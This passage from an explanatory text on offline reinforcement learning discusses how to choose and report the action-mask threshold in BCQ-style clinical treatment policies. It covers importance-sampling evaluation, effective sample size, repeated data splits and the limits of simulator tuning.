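This calculation assumes that q rises with the ratio, meaning that value estimates are more reliable for more common actions. That assumption fails when a rare action has plenty of records. The calculation also needs an estimate of q, which nobody can get without trying the actions. The quantilizer's limit on harm doesn't need q, because setting the limit only requires deciding what multiple of the trusted policy's expected harm is acceptable. However, it depends on having a policy that deserves that trust.

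*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) defines its threshold as an error rate. In each state, the learner keeps the behaviour policy's action unless a statistical test finds enough evidence that another action is better. The researchers ran the method on sepsis records at error rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In one state of Riverswim, a toy problem about swimming up or down a river, the learner's estimates were too uncertain for another action to pass the test, so it kept the behaviour policy's action, which was the better one.

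An error rate of 0.05 is as much a convention as a ratio of 0.3, but clinicians know what an error rate means. If none of 1,000 states had a better action, the learner would wrongly switch in about 50 of them, and clinicians can debate whether that is too many. The figure of 50 is right only if the method estimates its uncertainty correctly, which is hardest for the values of rare actions.

### Tuning on the records

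Even with most of these arguments, the user in practice has to try several thresholds and keep the best. With only recorded data, the user has to compare them by off-policy evaluation.

Clinical studies often use weighted importance sampling. It reweights the recorded patients according to how well their treatment matches what the new policy π would have done. β is the estimated behaviour policy, and the product runs over all the steps of a patient's treatment:

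weight of a patient = product of π(a|s) / β(a|s)

estimated value = sum of (weight × return) / sum of weights

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of (weights²)

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if they all have the same weight, and is close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight.

Suppose there are 3,000 test patients with twelve decisions each, and the new policy always recommends exactly one action. Only patients whose doctors took the recommended action all twelve times get any weight:

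| How often doctors take the recommended action | Expected number of matching patients |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 847 |
| 70% | 42 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 30% | 0.002 |

A looser threshold lets the learner choose actions from the lower rows of the table, so too few patients are left to evaluate the policies that a loose mask adds. This makes tuning partly circular, because a user wants to know whether rare actions are safe to allow, but the evaluation is trustworthy mainly for policies that avoid them.

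Researchers usually soften the learned policy so that more patients get some weight in the estimate. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang evaluated mixed policies that follow the learner 90 per cent of the time and the estimated doctors' policy the other 10 per cent. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then measures the value of the mixed policy rather than the learned one.

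In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) compared methods for ranking policies, using a sepsis simulator where they could check each ranking against the true one. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the policies best but took the most computing time, so they proposed screening candidates with a faster method and then applying fitted Q-evaluation to those that remained. However, fitted Q-evaluation can repeat the learner's mistakes when its value function is trained on the same few records, as the ECMO study illustrates.

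In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) showed that the same algorithm with the same settings can produce policies of very different quality when trained on different splits of the data. They used a sepsis simulator with 1,000 patients. Results also varied widely with the settings. The true scores of Liu and colleagues' MBS-QI ranged from about −12 to −3 across the settings.

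A single division into training and validation data can provably fail badly. Suppose the behaviour policy acts at random, so runs with a high reward are rare. If none of these runs lands in the training half, no algorithm can learn from them, and if none lands in the validation half, there is no way to tell which algorithm has learned from them. The chance of picking a bad algorithm therefore doesn't vanish, and the loss can be a large part of the highest possible return. In this example, averaging over many random divisions makes the probability of choosing the best algorithm approach 1.

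Nie and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data repeatedly, averaging each setting's validation scores across the splits, and retraining on all the data with the best setting. In simulated tasks from health care, education and robotics, this produced better policies than the alternatives they compared. For BCQ's threshold, they tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

Testing on one patient at a time fails with weighted importance sampling. With a single patient, the weight cancels out of the formula, so the estimate is that patient's actual return whatever the policy recommends.

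Averaging over repeated splits reduces the effect of any one unlucky split. But if sicker children get higher doses for reasons the records omit, every split contains the same bias, and averaging doesn't remove it. A smaller concern is that the best τ may be somewhat looser when retraining on all the data than it was for half, because twice as many records give better estimates for rare actions.

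Newer results show the circularity in patient records. Sun and Tang trained BCQ on 18,377 intensive-care stays, using eight thresholds and five random starts for each of four time-step lengths. They describe the threshold as absolute, so its values aren't comparable with τ. A policy earned 100 points for each patient who survived and none for each who died, and about 94 per cent survived.

The estimates were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. The survival rate alone could explain much of this, because an estimate that rests on a single patient has a 94 per cent chance of being 100. A search for the highest estimate will therefore tend to find policies that almost no doctor followed.

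To prevent this, Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size, which they set by hand at values between 40 and 300 for different versions of the data. They acknowledge that this could bias the results. Even so, the policies they selected didn't always meet the minimum on new patients. One policy, selected from a group with a minimum of 70, had an effective sample size of 2.2 on the test data. It also had a higher estimated value than any of the three policies it was compared with. Policies whose mask came from a neural network fell below the minimum in 9 of 16 cases, compared with 2 of 16 when the mask came from looking up similar patients.

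Requiring a minimum effective sample size also biases the choice of threshold toward strict ones. When a policy agrees with doctors, its evaluation weights patients more evenly, so policies with strict masks meet the minimum more easily. In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, the minimum was 200, and the best policies that met it had τ = 0.5. We can't tell whether 0.5 gives better treatment or is merely strict enough to evaluate. The researchers also showed results for other minimums, which is the right check.

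On the test patients, the new method scored 91.6, with a standard error of 2.1, compared with 90.3 for the clinicians. The estimate had an effective sample size of 178, from 2,894 patients. The difference of 1.3 points is less than one standard error, so the evaluation is too imprecise to show that the policy is better than the clinicians, let alone to distinguish between thresholds whose scores differ by a point or two.

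The size of the search adds to the difficulty. Eight thresholds, five random starts and 100 saved versions of each network make 4,000 candidates. If the errors of n estimates have a standard deviation of about σ, the largest error is at most σ√(2 ln n) on average, by a standard formula that Wang and colleagues apply to candidate actions. That is 4.1σ for 4,000 candidates, though the real figure is probably much lower because saved versions of the same network resemble one another. A separate test set keeps this error out of the reported score, but the search still favours candidates whose estimates are too high.

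*Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) selected its sepsis policies by effective sample size, then compared methods on the same measure. Effective sample size measures how well a policy can be evaluated from the records. An exact copy of the doctors' policy would get the highest possible score, so a better policy could not score higher.

Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, did not use importance weights. They trained discrete BCQ on trial data from 22,502 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents clots but causes bleeding at high doses. They tuned the threshold together with five other settings, then compared clinics in another trial with 5,730 patients. Each 10 per cent increase in agreement with BCQ's doses was associated with a 6.8 per cent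 improvement in the time patients spent in the target range, and with 11 per cent fewer strokes, other clots and major bleeds.

A short list of published dosing rules did about as well, with figures of 6.1 and 10 per cent. Clinics that dose carefully may also provide better care in general, which could explain part of both associations. But Petch and colleagues used outcomes from separate patients, and someone could repeat the comparison for masks with different thresholds to see whether the choice of threshold makes any difference.

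### Tuning in a simulator

In a simulator, the researcher can evaluate each policy by running it and counting the points. But the results only show which threshold would work best if the real world behaved like the simulator and real records looked like simulated ones.

A sweep in a simulator can still be useful, because it shows whether performance changes gradually with τ or collapses at some point, and whether noisier demonstrators call for a looser mask. It is much weaker evidence for a particular value of τ. The best threshold depends on how wrong the value estimates are for rare actions, how often good actions are rare and how many records there are, and all of these may differ in a hospital.

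A simulator built from the same records has to extrapolate the effects of rare actions, just as the value function does. If it wrongly predicts that a rare dose is harmless, a loose threshold will look excellent in simulation. A simulator that predicted the effects of rare actions accurately would leave much less need for a mask, because the learner could practise in it.

*Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* calibrated a simulator to a waste-treatment plant, trained continuous BCQ on about 2.7 years of simulated operation and tested it on another simulated year. The test year had unfamiliar operating conditions, but any error in the simulator's basic workings would affect both training and testing.

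They report using λ = 0.75 and say it balances high rewards against past operating habits. In the original continuous BCQ, 0.75 is the weight on the lower of two value estimates. If λ is the same parameter, it mainly controls how pessimistic the learner is, rather than how closely it follows past operation.

Tuning that uses true performance can also be easy to overlook in a study's method. In the simulated part of the factored-actions study, the researchers decided when to stop training by checking how well the policies really performed. That's acceptable for comparing two algorithms under equal conditions, but a hospital couldn't do the same, so its results would probably be worse than the published ones.

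### What to report about a threshold

No general argument determines the right threshold, so a study that uses a mask should at least show the effect of the one it chose. It can do much of this with only the records, the imitation model and the value function.

Suppose doctors choose among three treatments. Half the records are of mild cases, where the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Another 30 per cent are moderate, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and 20 per cent are severe, with 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. To keep the example simple, suppose the learner always gives rarer treatments higher estimated values. A sweep would then show:

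| τ | States left with one action | States where the mask changes the learner's choice | Doctors' choices the mask forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 70% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 100% | 24% |

At a threshold of τ = 0.3, the learner has no choice in half the states, so a good score would mostly reflect imitation. A researcher who tried only 0.3 and 0.5 would miss that the learner still has a choice in every state at 0.1. If the mask rarely changed the learner's choices at any threshold, the exact value of τ would matter little, and the researcher could report that.

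The sweep should list the estimated value next to the effective sample size at each threshold, for several random starts and several splits of the data, so that readers can see when a rise in estimated value comes with a collapse in sample size. The ECMO study did part of this for its three count thresholds by listing estimated value next to disagreement with clinicians. Readers also need the exact rule, because τ = 0.3 alone doesn't identify a mask, as the two software libraries show. The rule includes whether the threshold is relative or absolute, what kind of imitation model it uses and how strongly training smooths that model's probabilities.

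The remaining item is an assumption about how many times worse it is to give a harmful treatment than to miss a better one. The data can't supply this ratio, so someone has to choose it. If the report uses a ratio of nine, a clinician who thinks it should be fifty can ask for a stricter mask and see from the sweep how much performance would be lost.
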